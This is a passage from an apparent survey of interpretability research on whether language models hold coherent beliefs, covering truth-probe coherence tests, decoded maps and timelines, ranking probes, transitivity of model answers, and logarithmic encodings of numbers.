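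- T(C) ≤ T(P) and F(C) ≤ F(P), because C is true only when P is true, and false only when P is false.
- F(x) ≤ N(C), because C is neither whenever x is false.
- N(C) ≤ N(P) + F(x), because C is neither only when P is neither or x is false.

| Sentence | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: Oslo is in Norway | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| x: Surat is in India | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Given x, P (coherent) | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
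| Given x, P (incoherent) | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The last row breaks two conditions. Its probability of "false" is above 0.05, the value for P, and its probability of "neither" is below 0.15, the probability that x is false.

These conditions differ from the ordinary rules for updating on a premise. Suppose x has a probability of 0.5 and P is true exactly when x is. The ordinary probability of P given x is 1, but T(C) is only 0.5 because the conditional is neither true nor false when x is false. Dividing T(C) by T(C) + F(C) would recover the ordinary value, but Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad deliberately use T(C) itself, so that a shift from "true" to "neither" counts against a belief. For coherent readings, T(C) can therefore fall below T(P) but never rise above it, so the measure can detect beliefs that fail to survive the premise but not beliefs that the premise ought to strengthen.

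For every model and subject, at most 0.21% of the pairs satisfied all four conditions exactly. To measure how far the other pairs were from satisfying them, the researchers found the closest coherent set of nine probabilities, three for each sentence, and calculated the root-mean-square change needed to reach it.

| Subject | Stability (median across models) | Distance from coherence (median across models) |
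|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.88 | 0.015 |
| Medical uses of drugs | 0.71 | 0.052 |
| Word definitions | 0.74 | 0.062 |

For city locations, the typical correction was thus about 1.5 percentage points per probability, but confident readings are close to coherent almost automatically. If P, x and the conditional all get a probability of 1 for "true", they satisfy every condition. Suppose instead that P and x each get 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the conditional gets 0.93, 0.03 and 0.04. These readings break two conditions, but giving the conditional the same probabilities as P repairs both and moves the readings a distance of only 0.021. A probe that confidently recognised well-known facts could therefore score well even if it read something other than the model's beliefs.

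The stability scores are worse than they look. Nearly all the statements about cities concern different cities, so one should have no effect on belief in another. A stability of 0.88 means that about one in eight conditions lowered a typical belief to the threshold or below it, and for drugs the share was more than a quarter. The second probe may account for some of this, since the exact scores depend on the method. When the researchers probed sentences of the form "x and P" and calculated the conditional probability from those, the stability scores moved much closer to 1. But those estimates changed when the two halves of the sentence were swapped, even though "x and P" should be as probable as "P and x". The two methods agreed to some extent on which beliefs were more stable.

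Some evidence suggests that the scores reflect more than noise. After allowing for how strongly each model held a belief on its own, different models tended to have the same unusually fragile beliefs. In another experiment, the researchers paired beliefs of similar strength and repeatedly asked the model to reconsider its answers. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the difference was clearly above zero in only 11 and clearly below zero in one.

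### Coherent pairs, incoherent whole

The four conditions check one pair of statements at a time. As Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge, every pair can pass even if no single probability distribution fits all the statements together. Suppose a parcel can be in only one place, and a probe gives these readings:

| Statement | Probability | Probability given either of the others |
|---|---|---|
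| The parcel is in Paris | 0.5 | 0 |
| The parcel is in Lyon | 0.5 | 0 |
| The parcel is in Dijon | 0.5 | 0 |

Any two rows are coherent together. For example, Paris and Lyon could be the only two possibilities and equally likely. These readings also pass all four conditions for three truth values, with "Given that the parcel is in Lyon, it is in Paris" being false with probability 0.5 and neither true nor false with probability 0.5. But at most one of the three statements can be true, so their probabilities can't add up to 1.5.

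Checking three statements at a time would catch this error but miss a similar one. If four cities each have a probability of 1/3, any three add up to 1, but all four add up to 4/3. Similar examples exist for groups of any size, so passing every test on small groups doesn't guarantee that a model's readings as a whole are coherent.

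## Maps and timelines decoded from activations

A truth probe outputs a single number for each sentence, so researchers have to test it on sets of related sentences. Probes for places and dates output positions on a map or timeline. If a probe locates Paris, Lyon and Marseille, researchers can compare every distance and direction between them with the real ones.

### The 2023 maps

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected about 187,000 names of places, historical figures, artworks and news headlines. They ran each name through Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and recorded the activation of its last token. They then fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude for places and a date for everything else. The fitting method, ridge regression, finds the weights W that minimise

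‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where A holds the activations, Y holds the true coordinates or dates, and λ sets a penalty on large weights that limits how much the probe can memorise. The table gives the results for the largest model.

| Names | R² | Proximity error | Proximity error with a whole block held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 (country) |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 (state) |
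| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 (borough) |
| Historical figures, by year of death | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 (century) |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 (decade) |
| News headlines | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 (year) |

R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain, measured on names outside the training set. The proximity error for Paris is the share of all names whose predicted positions are closer to the real Paris than Paris's own predicted position. Random guessing gives a proximity error of 0.5 on average.

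Small neural network probes did barely better than linear ones. Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude beforehand made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name made the fit noticeably worse, much as random letters disturbed Schouten and colleagues' truth probes.

### What the labels impose

Researchers determine much of a decoded map through the labels they use to train the probe. These labels give the map two dimensions, put north at the top and measure position in degrees. Distances on the map satisfy the metric axioms by construction. The labels can also distort geography. Suva in Fiji is at about 178° east and Apia in Samoa at about 172° west, so they are only 10° of longitude apart on the globe. On the flat map that the probe is trained to produce, they are 350° apart, even if the model represents them as neighbours.

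A high R² on new names shows that the activations carry information about location, since the probe could have put those names in the wrong places, but it doesn't show that the model arranges places in space. As Gurnee and Tegmark point out, the model might only have a separate feature for each country. A latitude probe could then give "in France" a weight of 46 and "in Italy" a weight of 43, which would put every place at the latitude of its country's centre. The layout of the countries would come entirely from the labels used to train the probe. If differences within countries made up a tenth of the total variation in latitude, this probe would have an R² of 0.9.

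To test this possibility, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes without any places from one country and then applied them to that country. A probe that relied on country features would have no weight for the missing country's feature, so it couldn't locate places there. The actual probes did much better than guessing, with an error of 0.164. They tended to get the missing country's direction from the centre of the data right but its exact position wrong. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents the relative layout and that the probe memorises the conversion into degrees. They acknowledge that a hierarchy of broader features could also explain the result, since a feature for "in Western Europe", for example, would help a probe place France.

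Holding out a decade or a century made much less difference. A held-out decade usually lies between two decades in the training data, so the probe only has to interpolate. Interpolation still requires neighbouring decades to have similar activations, and they wouldn't if the model had a separate feature for each decade.

Another held-out test checked whether one probe works for different kinds of things, as Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity criterion requires. Leaving one type of place, such as natural landmarks, out of the probe's training data raised the average error for the missing type from 0.113 to 0.147. In the same test on songs, films and books, the error rose from 0.159 to 0.271.

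Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. One neuron in the smallest Llama model correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of artworks. When they fixed its activation at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, a film and a book appeared. This is better evidence that the model uses the information than a probe's fit is, because nobody trained the neuron on dates. The evidence about space is harder to interpret. Switching off one "space neuron" did the most damage to predictions of climate codes, such as the code for a tropical savanna, and a neuron that tracked climate would also correlate with latitude.

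### Distances without a probe

A more demanding test compares the activations directly, without a probe. A probe can ignore almost everything in an activation, so it can read latitude accurately even if latitude changes the activation by 1 unit and unrelated features change it by 100. The raw distance between two cities' activations would then depend almost entirely on the unrelated features. If raw distances match the real distances between cities, position must be one of the main ways in which the activations differ. A mismatch is less informative, because the model's map may occupy only a small part of the activation.

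The names of months and years pass this test. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) plotted the activations for these names along the directions of greatest variation. The months formed a circle, with December next to January, and the years formed a smooth curve. This method doesn't fit anything to dates, so labels could not have created these shapes.

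However, the same shapes appeared in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia. A word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, based only on which other words tend to occur near it. It doesn't process sentences, so it is unlikely to have beliefs about December.

Karkada and colleagues explain the shapes with a measure of how strongly two words i and j attract each other in text:

M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

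Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the two words occur close together, and PᵢPⱼ is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. M is 0 for unrelated words, 1 for words that occur together three times as often as chance predicts, and −1 for words that do so a third as often. Training produces vectors whose dot products approximate M. For months, M depends mainly on the gap between them, so January and March have about the same value as June and August. The dot products must therefore depend on the gap too. Points on a circle have exactly this property, because for months at angles θ₁ and θ₂,

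(cos θ₁, sin θ₁) · (cos θ₂, sin θ₂) = cos(θ₁ − θ₂).

The full solution adds faster waves with smaller amplitudes, which make the circle ripple.

Years don't wrap around, so their waves trace an open curve. A linear probe can still recover the year by adding the waves together. On a timeline running from −1 to 1,

x = (8/π²) [sin(πx/2) − (1/9) sin(3πx/2) + (1/25) sin(5πx/2) − …].

At x = 0.5, the first wave alone gives 0.57 and the first two give 0.51. The wavelengths in the theory differ slightly from these, but Karkada and colleagues likewise found that each extra wave made the decoded years more precise. The geometry remained when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months together. Many other words, such as "snow", vary with the time of year and carry the same information.

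Researchers knew that text contains geographic information long before large language models existed. Gurnee and Tegmark cite 2009 work by Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan, who recovered the rough relative positions of cities from how often their names occur together. In 2012 Louwerse and Nick Benesh did something similar for Middle-earth using *The Lord of the Rings*. A map decoded from word statistics can therefore be coherent even if the places on it don't exist.

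Gurnee and Tegmark reply that the earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Their own maps are far more detailed, but this seems to be a difference of degree, since Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts linear coordinates from co-occurrence alone. The maps can still be real under this theory, because a model trained only on text has to learn geography from patterns in text, as people do for most places they have never visited. But a good linear fit is weak evidence for anything beyond those patterns.

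### Compressed timelines

A probe trained on calendar-year labels learns to space the years evenly, so it can't show whether the model spaces them evenly. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) instead asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. Each model rated each pair separately, so these ratings, unlike distances on a decoded map, could violate symmetry or the triangle inequality.

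The larger models treated years as more alike the further they were from the present. For two years i and j on the same side of a reference year R, the formula that predicted the ratings best in most models was

d = |log|R − i| − log|R − j||.

For years on opposite sides of R, the two logarithms are added instead. With R = 2025 and natural logarithms, 2000 and 2020 are 1.61 apart, but 1600 and 1620 are only 0.05 apart. The formula is not a true metric, because it gives a distance of zero between two different years, 2024 and 2026. Li and colleagues fixed R at 2025 in advance. When they instead estimated R by finding where a model rated neighbouring years as least alike, they got clear estimates for only five models, and these ranged from 2010 to 2024.

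They also fitted linear probes to activations recorded while the models rated the pairs. In the last layers of the larger Llama models, the probes predicted distances centred on 2025 about as well as distances based on the plain logarithm of the year. The same activations can therefore yield two different timelines, depending on the labels used to train the probe, so a good fit to one timeline doesn't show that the model itself represents time that way.

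Word statistics could explain some of the compression as well. Li and colleagues found that embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, also compress the distant past and the distant future. Their vectors for future years were especially similar, probably because the training text describes few distinct events in those years.

### Combining directions

On a spatial map, directions should combine, so that "above and to the left" lies between "above" and "left". *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, using sentences such as "The cup is above the table" with 61 household objects and six relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because each sentence names the relation.

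The geometric predictions were more specific. The directions for "above" and "below" should be opposites, and the average activations for "above" and "left" should sum to a vector pointing the same way as the average for "above and left". Tehenan and colleagues tested both predictions on the full activations, and again after projecting the activations onto the few dimensions that best separate the relations. In the table, 0° means a perfect match and 90° means the directions are unrelated.

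| Prediction, at layer 24 | Full activations | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| "Above" is opposite to "below" | 63° | 12° |
| "Left" is opposite to "right" | 15° | 5° |
| "In front" is opposite to "behind" | 84° | 6° |
| Two directions add up to their combination (average of four) | 67° | 6° |

The projection may create much of the agreement between opposites. For example, the vectors (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, 0.87) have equal length and are 60° apart. They differ only along the horizontal axis, and projecting them onto it gives 0.5 and −0.5, which are exact opposites. The same happens with any two different vectors of equal length when they are projected onto the line along which they differ. The angles in the full activations are therefore a better test, and only "left" and "right" are close to opposite in them.

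The result for combinations is more impressive. If each combination fell just anywhere in the correct quarter of the plane, it would miss the middle of that quarter by 22.5° on average, but the observed miss was 6°. With three dimensions and twelve combinations, the average miss was about 20°. However, a model that only registered the words "above" and "left" could produce the same sums. A better test would use a relation that the text implies but doesn't state. For example, if the lamp is above the desk and the mug is below it, the lamp should be above the mug.

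Tehenan and colleagues also added each projected direction to the model's activations and asked it where the object was. The model gave the intended answer in 74.3% of cases, with rates of 100% for "above", "below" and "left", 79% for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind". The directions for "in front" and "behind" were almost perfect opposites after projection, so a good geometric fit was a poor guide to what the model used. The researchers made the change just before the model answered, so even the successes may have come from making a particular word more likely, without changing how the model represented the object's location.

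A model that uses a spatial map should also be able to work out what a scene looks like from another position. Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, tested this by giving models written descriptions of household scenes. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 89% on basic facts about objects but about 23% on questions that changed the viewpoint. On a set of yes-or-no questions that checked whether models stayed consistent when the scene rotated, Qwen2.5-7B scored 90% in English but 0% to 3% in most other languages, which suggests that it passed in English without tracking the scene. However, people who read the same descriptions got none of the viewpoint questions right, so failing them is not good evidence that a model lacks a map.

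### Two readings of the current year

If a model has one belief about what year it is, separate ways of reading that belief should agree and change together. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compared two such readings. Both come from the model's outputs, not from a probe, but the same test could apply to two probes.

One reading of the year a model treats as the present uses verb tense. After "In 1960 there", a model gives a high probability to "was", while after a year far in the future, words such as "will" are more probable. The tense reading is the first year for which present and future forms together become more probable than past forms. The other reading is the model's answer when asked directly for the year. In 13 models trained only to predict text, the tense reading was on average 0.85 years away from the end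 of the training data. In models also trained to follow instructions, both readings were within a year of the end of the data used in that later training.

The year a model states and the year implied by its choice of tense can stop matching when a prompt changes the current year. van Adrichem and colleagues gave a small OLMo 2 model each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250 as the current year. The model stated the new year correctly in 94.6% of cases, but its choice of tense matched that year in only 1.7%. When the prompt gave the year as 1988, for example, the model answered 1988 but still preferred the past tense for every year before 2022. The gap was smaller in some other models. A Qwen 3.5 model with 27 billion parameters stated the right year every time, and its choice of tense matched that year exactly in 53.3% of cases.

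Editing the small model's weights could move either reading, but no single edit moved both. For each of the eight target years, edits aimed at the tense reading brought it within six years of the target but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023. The two readings also seem to depend on different mechanisms. In a larger OLMo 2 model, swapping the activation along a single direction at the year's last token could switch the tense. The researchers found no comparable mechanism that worked across different ways of asking for the year.

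The two readings could agree at first without sharing a representation, because both came from training data that ended at about the same time. Simply counting how often each year occurs with each tense in a sample of OLMo 2's later training text gives nearly the same answer as the tense reading, with the switch between tenses in 2023 or 2024, as in the models. Agreement between two readouts is much better evidence of a single belief if they still agree after an intervention on one of them.

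It is less clear which of the two readings, if either, is the model's belief. The stated year may only show that the model follows instructions, and the tense may only be a habit of wording. On the fragmentation view, the model could have two beliefs that guide different outputs. A person pretending that it is 1988 would normally change both the date and the tense, so the mismatch is a failure of coherence even if the model is only supposing it is 1988.

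### When a matching structure is a representation

Decoded maps and timelines show that relations inside a model match relations in the world, a match that philosophers call a structural correspondence. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that such correspondences are too common to be sufficient for representation. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the frog wouldn't represent the asteroids.

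Williams therefore adds that the system must exploit the correspondence, and divides this into two conditions:

- Later processing must be sensitive to the internal relations. Neurons might differ slightly in colour, for instance, but nothing in the brain responds to those differences.
- The system's success at its tasks must depend on how closely the internal relations match the external ones. Rats may meet this condition. Each place cell in a rat's brain is most active in one location, cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together, and several models of navigation use these links to find short routes.

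For a language model, the external structure could be that of the world or that of the statistics of text. The two usually match, but not always. For example, text may well mention Australia with Sydney more often than with its capital, Canberra. Williams proposes shifting a model's activations towards the real structure in one condition and towards the textual structure in another. If the model exploits the real structure, the first shift should improve its performance more than the second.

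The standard for good performance depends on how developers trained the model. Williams imagines that Poland has just moved its capital to Kraków and most people haven't heard. "Warsaw" would still be the most probable next word after "The capital of Poland is", so producing it would be a success for a model trained only to predict text, but a failure for one also rewarded for truthful answers. Hofweber and colleagues make a similar distinction when they decide which models can have beliefs.

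Williams discusses a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues that comes close to the proposed test. They used a probe to find how activations varied with latitude and longitude, then shifted a city's activation towards or away from its correct coordinates. Shifts away made two models much worse at naming the city's country, while shifts towards the correct coordinates helped only slightly. This suggests that the models were sensitive to the direction the probe had found. But Chen and colleagues made no comparable shifts along the textual structure, so the result doesn't show which correspondence the models used.

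Comparisons between models give weaker evidence about task success. In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 15,000 questions about dates and times in five languages. They also measured temporal linearity, or how well linear probes can read calendar values from a model's activations. The table gives the correlation between linearity and accuracy across models.

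| Language | Correlation |
|---|---|
| English | 0.77 |
| Chinese | 0.75 |
| German | 0.44 |
| Arabic | 0.34 |
| Hausa | 0.10 |

In Arabic and Hausa, accuracy depended more on how badly the model's tokeniser broke up dates. The English and Chinese results are consistent with models using an ordered timeline to calculate with dates. But better-trained models may have both straighter timelines and better arithmetic, and Bhatia and colleagues didn't test whether changing the geometry changed accuracy. Their data on years cover only 1990 to 2024. A probe with thousands of weights can fit 35 values exactly, so a high R² is informative only for years left out of the fit.

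### Why a coordinate is not a belief

Even if a decoded map met both of Williams's conditions, the probe's output for Paris would be a pair of numbers, 48.9 and 2.4, which is neither true nor false. A pair of numbers has no negation, can't be joined to a claim with "and", and comes with no credence. If an activation for "Springfield" fitted the cities in Illinois and Massachusetts equally well, a probe trained to minimise squared error would put Springfield halfway between them, near Canton, Ohio, even though the model might give no probability to Springfield being there.

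Where in the sentence a probe reads the activation also matters. In these models, an activation depends only on the text up to that point, so the activation at "Paris" is identical in "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain". A coordinate read there can't depend on which country the sentence names. The model could still use that coordinate, among other things, to assess whether the claim is true.

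Researchers could test whether a decoded map is tied to a model's beliefs by combining the map probe with a truth probe. If the map puts Paris north of Lyon, the truth probe should give a high reading to "Paris is north of Lyon" and a low one to "Lyon is north of Paris". Changing the activations along the latitude direction so that the map puts Paris south of Lyon should then reverse both readings. A success would connect the map to statements that can be true or false. A map probe that had only learned a latitude for each country would usually fail, since both cities are in France. But a model trained on enough Tolkien might pass the same test for the towns of Middle-earth, so passing would not by itself show that the model takes the map to describe the real world.

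## Order and magnitude in rankings and numbers

A claim about order, such as "Canada is larger than China", is true or false, unlike a decoded coordinate. It has a negation and a converse, "China is smaller than Canada", and it should fit with other comparisons in a single ranking. Rankings and numbers therefore allow logical tests on statements as well as geometric tests on activations.

### Ranking without labels

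*Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) extends contrast-consistent search from yes-or-no questions to ranked lists, such as countries by area. The simplest version keeps the original loss and changes only the questions, which now compare two items, such as whether Canada is larger than China. Eight countries give 28 such questions, so a single list can supply enough data to train a probe.

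The other versions show the model one item at a time, in a text such as "The size of Canada is" followed by a blank. A linear probe turns each activation into a score s between 0 and 1, and only the loss compares the items. The margin loss for items A and B simplifies to

max(0, m − |s(A) − s(B)|),

where m is a minimum gap of 0.2. Scores of 0.8 and 0.3 give a loss of 0, and scores of 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.1. The triplet loss uses three items and requires C to be clearly closer to one of the other two:

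max(0, m − | |s(C) − s(A)| − |s(C) − s(B)| |).

The ordinal loss applies to the whole list at once. For four items, the probe has four outputs per item, and a perfect ranking gives the patterns 1111, 1110, 1100 and 1000. With these patterns as rows, the columns add up to 4, 3, 2 and 1. The loss penalises column totals that differ from these, and outputs far from both 0 and 1.

Stoehr and colleagues compared these probes with three kinds of prompt, which asked the model to compare two items, rate one item from 0 to 10, or order the whole list. Three of their six datasets tested facts, and the other three tested information in the prompt, such as product reviews. Probing did better than prompting for DeBERTa and GPT-2, which have 100 to 124 million parameters, and at least as well for MPT-7B, which has 7 billion. The triplet loss gave the best results on average.

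The scoring was generous because it counted a completely reversed ranking as correct. In the main experiments, the researchers also trained and scored each probe on the same list. A probe with hundreds of weights can put a few items in any order, so the good results must depend on which order training finds.

The losses for single items can't guide that choice, because they don't depend on which item has which score. If a probe gives Russia 0.9, Canada 0.6 and China 0.1, swapping these scores between countries leaves the total loss unchanged. An alphabetical ranking can therefore achieve as low a loss as a ranking by area, much as a coin toss can satisfy the original loss. A further experiment provides better evidence. The researchers trained probes on some lists and tested them on others, and the unsupervised probes were not far behind supervised ones, especially on datasets with few lists.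 Responding to Farquhar and colleagues' criticisms, Stoehr and colleagues say that they mainly want accurate rankings, which is a more modest aim than finding what a model believes.

### A cycle of three countries

A probe that judges each pair separately could give these readings:

| Statement | Reading | Reading for the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Russia is larger than Canada | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Canada is larger than China | 0.7 | 0.3 |
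| China is larger than Russia | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Every row sums to 1, as it should if no two countries are the same size, but the three favoured statements form a cycle. A probe with one score per country can't produce a cycle, because the differences s(Russia) − s(Canada), s(Canada) − s(China) and s(China) − s(Russia) add up to zero, so they can't all be positive.

Stoehr and colleagues introduced the ordinal loss partly to prevent cycles, but their margin and triplet probes can't produce cycles either. Only the pairwise probe can, and they turned its comparisons into a ranking by counting how often each item won and breaking ties by the strength of the readings. This removes any cycle from the final list.

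A cycle can be consistent with the probability axioms. In any order of the three countries, either one or two of the three statements are true, so coherent credences in them must add up to between 1 and 2. The readings in the table add up to 2.1, so they are incoherent. But suppose someone thinks three orders are equally likely: Russia–Canada–China, Canada–China–Russia and China–Russia–Canada. Each statement is true in two of the three orders, so its credence is 2/3. These credences are coherent, but because each is above 1/2, picking the country more likely to be larger in each pair produces a cycle. Checking the sum rather than looking for cycles avoids penalising a model for being uncertain.

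### Do a model's answers fit one order?

Published tests of these rules mostly use a model's answers instead of its activations. In *Do language models have coherent mental models of everyday things?*, Gu, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) asked GPT-3 and Macaw, a question-answering model, how the parts of 100 ordinary objects relate to one another. They measured how often each model broke a rule when its own answers made the rule apply.

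GPT-3 answered "true" to 13% of the questions and Macaw to 58%, and these rates strongly affect the results. The table therefore also shows the violations expected from a model that answers at random but says "true" just as often.

| Rule | GPT-3 | Random at GPT-3's rate | Macaw | Random at Macaw's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If A is next to B, B is next to A | 66% | 87% | 30% | 42% |
| If A surrounds B, B does not surround A | 23% | 13% | 65% | 58% |
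| If A is above B, B is below A | 71% | 87% | 34% | 42% |
| If A is inside B and B is inside C, A is inside C | 32% | 87% | 10% | 42% |

The comparison is rough because the share of "true" answers differs between relations, but both models broke the second rule more often than random answers would. One of them accepted both that an egg's yolk surrounds its shell and that the shell surrounds the yolk. A model would tend to do this if its answers depended partly on whether two parts go together, regardless of order. The same tendency could make the transitivity results look better than they should, because a model that accepts every claim about a group of closely associated parts never breaks the last rule.

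Gu and colleagues then used a constraint solver to find the most probable set of answers that broke no rule. Accuracy rose from 54% to 70% for GPT-3 and from 59% to 79% for Macaw. Enforcing consistency helped here, unlike in Paleka and colleagues' forecasting experiment, but the consistent answers were still wrong at least a fifth of the time.

Newer models also give answers that don't fit a single order. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven models to compare 50 US cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life, among other tasks. They allowed for noise by testing a probabilistic form of transitivity. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Any single ranking with independent noise in each item's score satisfies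 this rule. The models broke it more than such noise could explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed fixed.

Chawla and colleagues propose that each model behaves as if it drew on several rankings, each transitive. On city populations, the effective number of rankings was nearly 5 for OLMo 3 7B, about 3 for Qwen 2.5 14B, and 1 for two Gemma models. This would fit the fragmentation view of belief. However, the Gemma models also violated transitivity on populations even though a single ranking described them best, which is a difficulty for the proposal. Chawla and colleagues note that cycles can also result from comparisons along several dimensions or from noise that is correlated between items.

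### Orders stored in activations

A neural network can learn a whole order from comparisons of only some pairs. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, trained very small models to compare neighbouring items in a hidden order, and the models learned to judge items further apart correctly too. With 15 items, each item's position along the main direction of variation had a correlation of 0.96 with its rank, though this structure decayed with further training. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias* (2025) found in a similar experiment that the activations for pairs of items were ordered by how far apart the items' ranks were.

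Singh attributes the line to a penalty on large weights. If the model compares items by projecting them onto one direction, any other component of an item's vector adds to the penalty without improving the answers, so training removes it. This explanation assumes that each item has a single score, which already guarantees transitivity. But in the experiment, the network could have treated each pair separately, so its success on unseen pairs was not guaranteed.

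A model can also reach transitive answers without storing the items in order along a line. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) contrast reading an answer off a stored order with working it out step by step. Most people know immediately that windmills are larger than toasters. If they learn that Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen and Owen is taller than Zoe, they may have to chain the facts together to compare Leo with Zoe. Greater distance makes items on a stored line easier to tell apart, but it lengthens a chain of inferences and so leaves more room for error.

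Russin and colleagues found both effects in 40 people and in small networks. Of 18 large language models, 15 showed the same pattern. Their accuracy rose with distance for familiar facts, such as the order of countries by population, and fell with distance for invented people whose heights the prompt described. A probe that tests for a line is suited to the familiar facts. If it detects no line for Leo and Zoe, the model may still be able to work out who is taller.

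A language model may represent different kinds of order along different directions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Singh found nearly perpendicular directions for digits, size adjectives and months. This is weak evidence against a general direction for "more", because each direction came from about a dozen items and unrelated directions in a space this large are nearly perpendicular anyway.

### Linear or logarithmic

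Researchers can ask how a model spaces numbers as well as how it orders them. On a linear scale, 100 is ten times as far from 1,000 as it is from 10. On a logarithmic scale, the two distances are equal. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a conflict between AlQuabeh and colleagues, who found logarithmic spacing in the main directions of variation, and Zhu and colleagues, who concluded from linear probes that the encoding was linear. The conflict may be partly a difference in wording, because *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) describes Zhu and colleagues' result as a linear encoding of the logarithm.

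Cacioli's title refers to the finding that the smallest difference people notice between two stimuli is proportional to their size, a pattern that a logarithmic inner scale would produce. To look for such a scale, Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into simple sentences and measured the distance between the activations for every pair. In the best layers of Llama 3 8B, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83% to 88% of the variation in these distances, while differences between the numbers themselves explained 14% to 32%. The logarithmic scale also fitted better than a linear one at all 16 later layers of both main models, and for durations and lengths as well as numbers.

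Cacioli resolves the discrepancy by arguing that distances and probe accuracy measure different things. Distances reflect the whole activation, while a probe can read a small part of it, as with maps. A smooth logarithmic curve is also nearly straight over short stretches, which helps a linear probe.

An invented example shows how far the two measures can diverge. Let L be the base-10 logarithm of n, and suppose an activation contains two components, L and the much smaller 0.01L². The distance between two numbers then depends almost entirely on L, so the geometry is logarithmic. But a linear probe can calculate

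n = 1 − 31.5 × L + 4,050 × (0.01L²),

which is exactly right for 1, 10 and 100. The probe gives great weight to a component that barely affects the distances. Cacioli's own probes could not have settled the dispute, because with 4,096 weights and only 26 numbers they fitted perfectly at every layer.

A clear geometric pattern was also a poor guide to what the model uses. Shifting activations along the magnitude direction in layer 5 of Llama changed its answers to comparison questions 4.1 times as much as shifting them along random directions. In layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the ratio was only 1.2. Even in layer 5, the average change was under three percentage points. Later layers may also use magnitude in ways that shifting activations along one line can't reveal.

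### How digits can imitate size

Logarithmic spacing could come from the way people write numbers. A model that recorded only how many digits a number has would put 1 to 9 in one place, 10 to 99 one step away and 100 to 999 one step beyond that. Each tenfold increase would add one step, as on a rough logarithmic scale.

A probe can also appear to find a linear scale when the model only encodes separate digits. For 347, the probe can multiply the digits by 100, 10 and 1 and output 300 + 40 + 7 = 347, even if nothing in the model represents 347 as an amount. Cacioli cites evidence from Levy and Geva that models do encode digits separately, each on a circle where 9 is next to 0. Veselovsky and colleagues found that the distance between two numbers' representations in a model depends partly on how many characters differ in their written forms.

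| Pair | Numerical difference | Difference in logarithm | Character changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 399 and 400 | 1 | 0.001 | 3 |
| 299 and 399 | 100 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 99 and 100 | 1 | 0.004 | 3 |
| 9 and 900 | 891 | 2 | 2 |

Pairs like the first two are the most useful for distinguishing size from spelling, because the pair closer in size is further apart in spelling.

Cacioli found that logarithmic magnitude by itself accounted for 55% to 63% of the variation in distances, while digit count by itself accounted for 8% to 15%. However, this comparison doesn't test a code that combines digit count with the first digit. Such a code would place 347 somewhere between 300 and 399, which is close to its position on a logarithmic scale.

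Models may also represent numbers with periodic codes. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports that different families of models develop almost equivalent representations of numbers built from sine waves. A wave that repeats every ten numbers tracks the last digit but not overall size. Cacioli planned to look for such waves only if the other scales fitted badly. They didn't, so waves could still exist alongside the logarithmic pattern.

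### Decoding a size and comparing two

Yuchi and colleagues tested whether models represent the size of numbers when the notation varies, as when asked whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. They trained linear probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number. On artificial questions, the probes for Mistral 7B had an R² above 0.998 and a typical error of 2.3%. On numbers in scientific papers, R² fell to 0.51 and the typical error rose to 19%. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers play many roles in real papers and that the model may represent these roles in different subspaces, which a single linear probe can't capture.

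Even a 2.3% error in a probe's estimate of either number could reverse the order of 570 and 580, since 580 is only 1.8% larger. Comparisons based on two decoded sizes became less accurate when the numbers differed by less than a factor of two, and were no better than guessing when they differed by less than about 15%.

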